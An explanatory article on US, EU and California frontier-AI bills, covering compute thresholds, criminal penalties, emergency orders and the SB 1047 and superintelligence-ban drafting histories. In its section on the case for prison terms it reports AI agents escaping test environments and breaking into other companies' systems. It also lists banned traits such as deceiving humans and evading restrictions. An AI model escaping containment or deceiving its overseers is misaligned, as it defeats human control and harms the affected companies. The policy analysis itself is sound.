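# Frontier AI safety bills with compute limits and criminal penalties: what lobbying removes and what survives

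## What are compute limits, criminal penalties and emergency powers in an AI bill?

Frontier AI safety bills are proposed laws on the most capable general-purpose AI models, which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train at great expense. Their sponsors want to prevent rare but very large harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without supervision, or escaping its developer's control. Legislators in California, New York, the US Congress, the European Union and Canada have worked on such laws in the 2020s. Many of the bills define which models they cover by the amount of computation used in training. Some add prison terms for developers, and some let an official halt a model in an emergency.

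Few of these bills become law as introduced. A provision is "cut" if legislators delete it and "narrowed" if they reduce its reach. People usually disagree about whether such a change weakens or improves a bill, since a company may call a clause unworkable when an advocate calls it essential.

### Training compute

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts as the model processes text. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, warn against confusing this total with a computer's speed in operations per second. By their figures, one Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Reaching 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in most of the American bills, would take roughly half a million of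 these chips running at full speed for a week.

A developer can estimate the total before training starts, from the number of parameters and the number of tokens (the word fragments into which software splits the training text). Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, explain where the rule comes from. Passing one token through the model costs about two operations per parameter. Working backwards to find out how each parameter should change costs about twice that, so four more. Six operations per parameter per token gives

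training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the 10^25 threshold in the EU's AI Act but below the 10^26 threshold in a typical American bill, so the developer would have extra duties only under the EU law. To reach 10^26 FLOP, the developer would have to train the model on about 42 trillion tokens.

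Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a real model of about this size. The formula puts it at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a more detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, only those parameters count. A second method multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips for Llama. If each ran at 40% of a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second, they would perform 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP in about nine weeks and 10^26 in about six months.

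It is less settled which compute to count. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) require developers of the largest models to include the compute they spend generating private synthetic training data, even for samples they throw away. They may leave out safety testing, failed experiments, and the training of a "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one. The Commission accepts an estimate that is accurate to within 30%. For the worked example, that means anything from about 2.5 to 4.7 × 10^25, which is still between the two thresholds.

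Heim and Koessler argued for counting only the main training run, partly because later fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the computation and, in the largest case they knew of, about 14%. But a year later Erben and colleagues (Heim among them) wrote that the link between the main run and a model's abilities had weakened, as developers turned to synthetic data and to computation when a model is used. The *FRONTIER Act*, a US House bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) along with the original run.

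### Thresholds and caps

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a company may still train a model but must take on legal duties, such as notifying a regulator, testing for dangerous abilities, publishing a safety plan or hiring an auditor. A compute cap forbids training above a set amount, permanently or for a time. People call both "compute limits", but most bills described that way contain only a threshold.

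Some bills restrict the release of models above a compute threshold. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would bar anyone from deploying a model trained on more than 10^26 operations without taking part in a Department of Energy testing programme, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which Senator Mitt Romney introduced in the US Senate with four colleagues, would have let a new Under Secretary of Commerce review models above the same threshold and prohibit their deployment. Neither bill limits the amount of compute that developers can use for training.

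Compute is a convenient but poor measure of how dangerous a model is. It correlates with what a model can do, a company knows it in advance, and an outsider such as a cloud provider can check it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) gives the ease of spotting potentially dangerous systems ahead of time as the main reason lawmakers use compute thresholds. But some models trained with enormous compute are harmless, some small ones are dangerous, and better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires. Heim and Koessler conclude that a threshold should serve as a first filter for choosing which models regulators examine, with tests of those models then determining what precautions the developer must take.

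By that reasoning, a compute threshold is too crude to serve as a cap. The argument for a cap is that tests may miss a danger until a finished model already poses it. That concern is closer to the thinking behind the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced development, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

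Drafters often add a financial test because compute gets cheaper every year, so a fixed compute limit that covers five giant companies today will later cover universities and start-ups. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, uses two tiers. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a company that passes 10^26 operations is a frontier developer and must publish a short report on each model. Only a frontier developer that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before must write and follow a full safety framework.

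The FRONTIER Act uses revenue and AI development spending together to define its tiers. The middle tier starts at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending over three years, and the top tier at $5 billion and $10 billion. The spending test matters because a high revenue threshold alone would miss a laboratory that has raised billions but sold very little.

The power to change a bill's thresholds later can matter as much as the initial thresholds. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could narrow the law's coverage by raising the compute, revenue and spending thresholds through regulation, but only Congress could lower them. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would let the Energy Secretary propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress approved it.

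### Penalties, and who faces them

The mildest sanction is a civil penalty, a sum payable to the state without a criminal conviction. SB 53 sets it at up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and the state's Attorney General enforces it. The FRONTIER Act's ordinary penalty is also $1 million, but it applies per violation per day, so a month-long breach could cost $30 million. European fines for general-purpose models can reach 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

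A government can also ask a court for an injunction, which is an order to do something or to stop doing it. This can hurt a company more than a fine, because the judge can halt a product, and anyone who disobeys is in contempt of court. Romney's bill allowed this by letting the US Attorney General seek "appropriate relief" in the federal district courts.

An early version of California's SB 1047 required developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Under such a law, a person who knowingly signs a false certificate commits a crime. A developer who tests a model badly but reports the results honestly does not commit perjury, even if the model later causes harm.

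The most serious charge is a felony for the forbidden act itself. Romney's bill carried up to ten years in prison for knowingly deploying a model that the Under Secretary had prohibited. The FRONTIER Act makes it a crime to willfully violate an emergency order. PolicyRisk, a bill tracker, lists the penalty as a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. Both offences require defying a specific government decision, so a developer who builds a dangerous model, or whose model kills people, commits neither unless an official has first told the company to stop.

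In a civil case the government normally has to show that a violation is more likely than not. In a criminal case it must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and for most serious crimes it must also meet a mental state requirement, which concerns what was in the accused's mind. The common grades, from easiest to hardest to prove, run roughly like this:

- Negligence: the accused should have seen the risk.
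- Recklessness: the accused saw a serious risk and went ahead anyway.
- Knowledge: the accused was aware of what they were doing.
- Willfulness: in most federal crimes, the accused also knew that the conduct was unlawful.

Changing one of these words can greatly narrow an offence without changing the maximum sentence. The wording matters less where the crime is disobeying an order. Romney's bill required the Under Secretary to notify the developer of any prohibition, so a developer that violated one would struggle to plead ignorance. Drafters can also widen an offence to cover more than the violation itself. Hawley's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act* (2025), a Senate bill to forbid trade in AI technology with China, covers anyone who willfully commits, attempts or conspires to commit a violation, and anyone who aids and abets one.

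Who can be charged depends first on the bill's definitions. Romney's bill defines a "person" as an individual or an entity, so prosecutors could charge the company, the executive who approved the release, or both. Under US federal law, a company is generally liable for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit. A company cannot go to prison, so a conviction means fines and the consequences of a criminal record.

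An individual officer is harder to convict. Prosecutors usually have to show that the officer took part in the offence or aided it, with the required state of mind. Some public health offences with no mental state requirement are an exception. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rodents in a warehouse because he had the authority to fix the problem. A bill that requires knowledge or willfulness leaves little room to convict an officer on that basis. The chief executive of a large laboratory would be at risk mainly if emails or witnesses showed that he knew of the order and let the model run.

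### Emergency orders

An emergency order is a government order to restrict, suspend or shut down a model because of a serious and immediate danger. The strength of this power depends on who may issue the order, what evidence they need, and whether a court must agree first.

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order that stops a company from developing a model, using it internally or selling it. The Secretary must make a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk that the model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination. Provisional orders expire after 45 days and final orders after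 90, and renewal requires a new finding.

No judge has to approve the order in advance. The company can demand a fast administrative hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to the federal courts in Washington. The order stays in force in the meantime, and the penalty for violating it is up to $10 million per violation per day, or up to $900 million for one violation that lasts the full 90 days. Under the same section, no other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds by any other route.

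The alternative is to make the government go to court first, so that a neutral judge reviews the case before the company loses any business. A federal judge can grant a temporary restraining order within hours if the danger is immediate and the harm irreparable. But going to court still takes time, and a judge with no technical staff has to weigh evidence that may be classified or only a few hours old. How much that matters depends on how fast one expects a dangerous model to do damage, which is a technical question.

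Several other powers resemble emergency powers. Romney's Under Secretary would have had 90 days to review a model before release, but that is a licensing decision and doesn't depend on an emergency. The European Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk or recall a model from the market, a power that has applied since August 2026. An emergency order is of little use if nobody can shut the system down, and the AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced in July 2026, would require developers of advanced systems to maintain the means to do so, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*.

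### Where the text can change

A bill's sponsor controls only the first version. After introduction, the bill goes to one or more policy committees, whose members can rewrite it before they vote, and then to the full chamber. It then goes through the same steps in the other chamber. If the second chamber changes the text, the first must agree to the new version or the two must negotiate a common one. The governor or the president then signs or vetoes the bill.

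SB 53 shows that important changes to a bill can come late. An early analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a bill with independent audits from 2030 and a harm threshold of more than 100 people. The version of September 5, 2025 had no audit requirement. The maximum civil penalty had fallen from $10 million to $1 million, and the harm threshold had fallen to 50 people, which, taken alone, widens the law. The committee's analysts later wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", and cautioned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. The Senate had passed the bill 37–0 before it went to the Assembly. On September 13 the Senate accepted the Assembly's version 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and the bill was law by the end of the month.

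In California, a bill that would cost the state more than a small amount must also pass the appropriations committee of each house, which places it on a "suspense file" and decides hundreds of such bills in a single hearing. The committee can stop a bill without explaining why, or pass it with amendments that its chair announces in a sentence. The committee's formal task is to review cost, but its amendments need not be about money. Outsiders find it harder to learn who asked for what at this stage than at any other.

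New York has an unusual practice that lets the governor negotiate changes to a bill after both houses have passed it. Her office agrees on the changes with the legislature's leaders in return for her signature. She signs the original bill, and the legislature passes the changes the following session in a second bill, called a chapter amendment. For some months, the enacted text is one that both sides have already agreed to replace. Comparing the bill that passed with the bill the governor signed therefore shows none of the negotiated changes.

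A Congress lasts two years, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses and must be reintroduced in the next Congress under a new number. Romney introduced his bill on December 19, 2024, fifteen days before that Congress ended, so it lapsed without opponents having to vote it down. The FRONTIER Act was referred to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space and Technology on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Opponents can therefore often defeat a federal bill just by delaying it. Sponsors may also reintroduce a lapsed bill with different text, in which case no amendment will show what they dropped.

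A state provision that survives all of this can still be lost to preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, and Congress can specify which state rules it displaces. The FRONTIER Act would forbid states to impose new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party audits or incident reporting. Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws it has in mind. States would keep their generally applicable laws, their protections for minors and their rules on how people use AI. A company that dislikes a state requirement could use a federal bill of this kind to get rid of it without persuading any state legislators. Supporters of regulation may have to give up state laws they have already won in exchange for national emergency powers.

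## What do the strictest proposals say?

The strictest proposals would ban developers from training models using more than a set amount of compute, or from building some kinds of AI, and would imprison people who break the rules. Consultants and advocacy groups wrote the early proposals. The most developed version now before Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced in September 2026. Superintelligence generally means AI that outperforms humans at most intellectual work.

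### Proposals from 2024 and 2025

Gladstone AI, a small consultancy, wrote *Defense in Depth* (2024) under a contract with the US State Department, which did not endorse its conclusions. The plan called for a new federal agency that would set two compute thresholds for training AI models. Developers would need the agency's permission to train a model above the lower threshold, and training above the upper one would be illegal. As an example, the plan suggested a cap just above the compute used for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, the largest models of the time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that they used about 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP, respectively. The plan also urged officials to consider making it illegal to publish powerful models' parameters, with prison as a possible penalty.

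A month after Gladstone's plan came out, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a model bill, which is draft text offered to legislators. Its *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* sorted AI systems into four levels of concern and required permits for the more worrying ones. It would have given a new agency emergency powers to halt dangerous work and made some violations crimes. Developers would have had the burden of satisfying the agency before they started training. Romney's bill of the same year would have left developers free to train but required a review of the finished model before release.

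A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, has the lowest cap of the three. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have countries ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any later round of training above 10^23 FLOP. Developers would have to declare smaller runs, down to 10^22 FLOP, and let inspectors monitor them. Owners of more than about 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities.

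These numbers are very low by the industry's standards. The 16,384 H100 chips that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 42 hours. Under the cap, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens could have about 11 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a good desktop computer. The draft sets the limits this low because better algorithms let developers get more from the same compute. For the same reason, it would restrict some research into those algorithms.

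### The pause on advanced AI

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act combines a temporary pause on large models with a permanent ban on superintelligence. The pause applies to "advanced AI systems", which the House bill generally defines as systems trained with at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Including integer operations closes a possible loophole, since chips can do some of the arithmetic in whole numbers, which counting only floating-point operations would miss.

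A new Secretary of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the compute threshold every year, with cheaper chips as a reason to raise it and better algorithms as a reason to lower it. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, lets its regulator raise the thresholds but not lower them.

During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. Taken literally, the ban on modification would also stop a developer from retraining a released model to fix a safety fault. Products already on the market could apparently stay, unless the permanent ban covered them.

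Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause would start immediately and last until a new federal department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Any company that built or sold advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. The 10^25 line would therefore start as a compute cap and later become a compute threshold.

The bill sets no date for this change. How long the pause lasted would depend on how quickly Congress funded the department, the president filled its posts and officials wrote the rules. A president who wanted a longer pause could leave posts empty, while one who opposed the law could appoint people quickly and have them write weak rules. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 ruled out mandatory licensing of new models, according to The Standard, so his administration would have had little enthusiasm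 for a charter system.

### What a line at 10^25 would catch

The EU's AI Act also uses 10^25 FLOP, but only to trigger extra duties. A cap at that level would stop work on a large share of the industry's main models. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 publicly announced models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. That count is over a year old and excludes unannounced models, so the current number is certainly higher. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above the 10^26 FLOP threshold that most American bills use.

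Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model trained on 15 trillion tokens crosses the 10^25 FLOP threshold at about 111 billion parameters. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same text stays below it, at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used roughly 4 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the threshold, and Meta's cluster would have passed the threshold in less than 18 days.

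The ban on fine-tuning would also cover outside users of Llama, whose parameters Meta published in 2024. Anyone with enough hardware can download and adapt the model. A university laboratory that fine-tuned its copy on medical records would be modifying an advanced AI system, even if the fine-tuning used a tiny fraction of 10^25 FLOP.

### The permanent ban

Sanders and Casar's permanent ban applies regardless of compute. According to Stan, the bill forbids building or deploying a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says the bill also forbids acquiring and distributing such systems.

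A further clause covers systems that are not yet superintelligent but have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, counts six of these in the text. They include the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research and development, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions.

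Schlangen reports that no person could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that showed any one of these traits, even if the company used it only internally. The clause would therefore apply to investors and to people who keep a copy of a model, as well as to the laboratory that trained it. For most developers it would matter more than the ban on superintelligence, because some of the listed traits already exist to some degree.

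### How the definition changed in September

Sanders and Casar announced the bill on September 3, 2026, before releasing its full text, and introduced it on September 23. The definition of superintelligence changed between those dates. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary of September 3, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance. The September 23 press release, which Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reproduces, uses only "exceeds", and Stan's account of the bill text agrees.

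| Part of the definition | Summary of September 3 | Press release of September 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with humans | "match or exceed" | "exceeds" |
| Breadth | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | "most domains" |
| Systems that could easily be changed to qualify | included | not mentioned |
| Danger to humanity | disempowerment | destruction or disempowerment |
| Danger to the US government | "overthrowing or undermining" | "overthrowing" |

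The first two changes narrow the ban. Researchers often use "artificial general intelligence" for AI that equals human reasoning and "superintelligence" for AI that exceeds it. The "match or exceed" wording would have banned both, at least for systems with a wide enough range of abilities. A model as good as a human at many kinds of work but better at only a few would have been illegal under the first wording. It would probably be legal under the second, unless it had one of the precursor traits.

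Neither the sponsors' statements nor the news coverage of the bill's introduction gives a reason for the new wording. A company or an adviser may have asked for it, or the summary may simply have been loosely worded, or the drafters may still have been choosing between two versions. The press release that the sponsors' offices issued with the summary on September 3 already differed from it. That release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, described systems that "surpass human intelligence", which is close to the later text. Because the difference arose before the bill was introduced, no committee amendment or vote shows who wanted the new wording.

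### The department and the penalties

The bill would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of scientists. According to Roll Call, companies would have to submit plans to the department before developing an advanced system and get its final approval before releasing one to the public. Tom's Guide reports that the department could inspect models and order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperable. The sponsors also want the department to supervise the removal of dangerous abilities from models and the destruction of any superintelligence.

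The longest prison sentence is 20 years. Tom's Guide reports that it applies to certain company decision-makers, and to individuals outside companies, who recklessly violate the law. The Standard adds that other people could face a 10-year ban from the AI industry.

The recklessness standard in Sanders and Casar's bill is much easier for prosecutors to meet than the standards in Romney's and Obernolte's bills, which require a knowing or willful breach of a government decision. Under Sanders and Casar's bill, no official would first have to tell the company to stop, because the law itself would forbid the conduct. A prosecutor could rely on a memo in which safety staff warned an executive that a model had a forbidden trait, if the executive then approved more work on it. An executive who sincerely believed the model would turn out to be legal might still have no defence if the evidence showed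 that he had seen a serious risk that it would not.

For companies, the sponsors propose what they call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes this as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and ends its business permanently. Tom's Guide describes the bill's sanctions less dramatically, as loss of authorization to operate and forfeiture of the intellectual property and assets connected with the violation. Most American companies get their charters from a state such as Delaware, but the federal government could itself revoke the bill's federal charter.

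Forfeiture of intellectual property may be the harshest of these penalties for a laboratory, since a laboratory's value lies largely in its models and code. Forfeiture would also stop the owners of a dissolved company from moving its model to a new company.

### A limit on buildings

Six months earlier, Sanders had proposed limiting physical capacity. The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, S. 4214, would stop the construction of new data centers and upgrades to existing ones "until legislation is enacted that safeguards the public" (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable protections. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez joined Sanders in announcing the bill.

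A moratorium on data center construction is easier to enforce than a compute cap. A large data center takes years to build and needs permits and a power connection, whereas checking how many operations a company used on a model requires access to its records. But the moratorium limits the industry's total computing power, not individual training runs. A developer that already had Meta's cluster could still train a model above 10^25 FLOP every three weeks. The moratorium would take effect slowly, as companies ran out of room for new chips, and it would also restrict hospitals and online shops that rent computing power.

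This bill also has wider aims. The findings in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) cite a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could displace half of entry-level office jobs within five years. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that about 33 of some 45 local ballot measures restricting data centers passed in November 2026, but that voters were mainly concerned about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. The results are therefore weak evidence of support for a limit on AI training.

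### The case for prison terms

The sponsors point to the AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that escaped test environments in the summer of 2026 and broke into other companies' systems. They compare a 20-year sentence with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. They argue that when a single violation could kill millions of people, the law has to prevent the first one, because nobody will be able to collect damages afterwards.

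The comparison with nuclear law is fair on sentence length but weaker on the mental state required. Under federal law, helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme carries up to 20 years, and taking part in the unauthorized development of an atomic weapon carries 25 years to life. Both offences require the accused to have acted knowingly or willfully. Sanders and Casar propose a sentence no longer than these but would impose it for recklessness. What nuclear law prohibits is also easier to identify, since a physicist can tell whether a device is an atomic bomb.

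Another argument for criminal penalties is that large companies can treat fines as a business expense. SB 53's maximum civil penalty of $1 million is less than a day's worth of sales for a company with $500 million in yearly revenue, the smallest that has to write a full safety framework. A company that expects to earn hundreds of billions by being first to build a much better model may rationally pay the fine and carry on. Executives can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders or insure against it. A criminal ban also helps a cautious executive who wants to stop but fears that competitors won't, because their executives would face the same sentence.

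But legislators could also set larger fines. The FRONTIER Act's penalty of $10 million a day for defying an emergency order is nearly three quarters of the daily revenue of a company that earns $5 billion a year. Lawmakers could also tie penalties to turnover, as the EU does, or dissolve the company. The argument that prison is needed because companies can absorb fines is therefore strongest where no fine could be large enough to deter them. A company that expects either to dominate the industry or go bankrupt has little reason to care how much it would owe after a catastrophe, but its managers would still care about going to prison.

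Sanders' office also argues that the bill only holds companies to their own promises. OpenAI and Meta said in 2025 that they would halt development if their technology outgrew their ability to operate it safely, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. These promises support some kind of binding rule, but they are weaker support for this bill, because the companies promised to stop under conditions they would judge themselves, and the bill would stop them all at 10^25 FLOP.

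Some people inside the industry agree with the sponsors. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI and a Google DeepMind engineer who was speaking only for himself. Both endorse a ban on superintelligence, but their quoted statements don't cover penalties for breaking it.

### Objections and replies

There is no agreed test for superintelligence. A jury would have to decide whether a system exceeded humans in "most domains", with no list of domains and no rule for whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert. The US Constitution requires a criminal law to give people fair notice of what it forbids, and in *Johnson v. United States* (2015) the Supreme Court struck down part of a federal sentencing law because it was too vague. The other half of the definition, whether a system could disempower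 humanity, is even harder to test because no laboratory can do so safely.

Supporters can reply that the department would turn the definition into specific tests, as regulators do for dangerous drugs, and that the compute line is already precise. The first reply works only if nobody faces prosecution before those tests exist, but the pause would start at once, when the department still had no staff to write them. The compute line gives fair notice of the pause but doesn't clarify the permanent ban, which applies to models of any size.

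Schlangen's main objection is that the bill would outlaw AI that companies already have. The sponsors said in their September 23 release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and both abilities are precursor traits. Schlangen also cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Under the bill, a decision-maker could go to prison over whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating AI research, which is a matter of opinion.

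Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. But he said in the September 23 release that it would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, including AI's ability to develop new AI. So the sponsors seem to want the clause to cover some current systems. The department's power to supervise the removal of dangerous abilities suggests that they expect developers to fix such models rather than go to prison for having them. If so, the bill could give developers a fixed period to report and remove a dangerous ability before any crime occurs.

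Without a grace period of that kind, a recklessness standard could discourage companies from testing their models for deceptive behaviour, because finding it would create evidence against their own executives. Deliberately avoiding the tests might itself be reckless, but it would leave prosecutors with less evidence. A specific duty to test would address this problem better than longer prison sentences.

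The most common political objection is that AI development would move abroad, above all to China, where American prosecutors would have little power over a laboratory. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. He answered that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument against self-regulation, but it leaves open what happens if China continues.

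Sanders addressed China more directly, recalling that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. His bill would have the new department work with the State Department on international agreements and use export controls to slow development elsewhere. But the United States kept building nuclear weapons during the talks, and both sides accepted limits and inspections together. That history is better support for something like the 2025 draft treaty than for an immediate American pause. Supporters of the pause could answer that arms control had decades to work and AI may not allow that much time.

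Some critics accept the danger but distrust the remedy. Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, an opinion column in a conservative outlet, argues that a cabinet department with power over which systems go ahead would become a political prize. The scientific advisory board only partly addresses this concern, because it would only advise, and the president could normally dismiss the secretary at will. Brendan Steinhauser runs the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that had called for an enforceable deal between Trump and China's President Xi Jinping. He credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse the ban, and asked for "a more measured approach".

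### Where the bill stands

The Senate version of the bill, S. 5493, went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The House version, H.R. 10538, which Casar formally introduced on September 24, went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Both were still there in November 2026, and neither committee had amended its version. The text therefore still reflects what the sponsors want and doesn't yet show which provisions they would give up to win votes.

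Both bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. In September the Associated Press judged the proposal unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Landes reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and that Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, an original House backer of the bill, then called for putting a pause and a superintelligence ban at the top of the party's agenda. The president could still veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

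In an interview released on November 11, Casar said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, would be an important priority in the new Congress and might attract Republican support. Schlangen notes that the current bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. A skinny bill would need a definition, and it could leave out the department, the compute line and the 20-year sentence without a vote in Congress to cut them.

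## What was removed from California's SB 1047 before it was vetoed?

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. Legislators amended it at least nine times before both houses passed it in late August, according to the dates on the bill and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024). They removed the perjury clause, a new state agency, price rules and a duty not to train models that were too risky. They also narrowed the civil penalties and lowered the safety standard required of developers. The compute threshold, the shutdown requirement and the customer checks were still in the bill when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

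### The first text

The February version, the California State Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered any model trained in 2024 with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. It also covered models that one could reasonably expect to perform about as well on standard tests, even if they used less compute, and it had no financial test.

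Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to one, allowing for later modifications. Hazardous capabilities included making it much easier to build a mass-casualty weapon, or to do $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A developer that made the determination had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury, and was then exempt from most of the other duties.

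A developer that could not make it had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down promptly and write a detailed safety and security protocol. It had to follow state and federal guidance as well as "industry best practices", and file a certification of compliance every year. It could not train the model at all if an unreasonable risk remained that someone, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. This was the closest SB 1047 came to a compute cap, although the duty depended on an assessment of risk.

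The bill created a Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology. The Division would review the certifications, write safety standards, accredit outside auditors and charge developers fees to cover its costs. It would also appoint a committee to advise the governor on when an AI incident justified a state of emergency. The Division could not halt a model itself; the Attorney General had to ask a court to order it.

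When a customer bought enough computing power to train a covered model, companies that rent out very large computing clusters had to record who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the cluster for, and keep the records for seven years. The rule applied to clusters with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second. That is about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at 10^15 operations per second each, or fewer if one counts their faster low-precision arithmetic. A separate section required developers and cluster operators to publish uniform prices.

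The maximum civil penalty was 10% of the model's development cost, excluding wages, for a first violation and 30% for a later one. A developer that had spent $100 million, not counting wages, therefore risked a penalty of up to $10 million and then up to $30 million. The Attorney General could seek these penalties even if the violation had harmed nobody. A judge could also order the developer to delete the model, but only in response to actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

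### Changes in the spring

The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) heard the bill on April 2. The April 16 version of the California State Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) renamed the positive safety determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional. It also let the Attorney General choose whether to sue over a suspected violation, replacing the first text's "shall" with "may."

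Unlike the first text, this version also protected developers who wrongly claimed the exemption. A developer that made a "good faith error" would count as complying if it reported the mistake within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the other duties.

The Senate passed the bill 32–1 and sent it to the Assembly, where the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed larger changes for its hearing on June 18. The committee cut the exemption, which widened the bill because developers of all covered models would now have to meet every duty, even if they thought their model was harmless. It also added mandatory third-party audits from 2028 and placed a five-member Board of Frontier Models over the Division.

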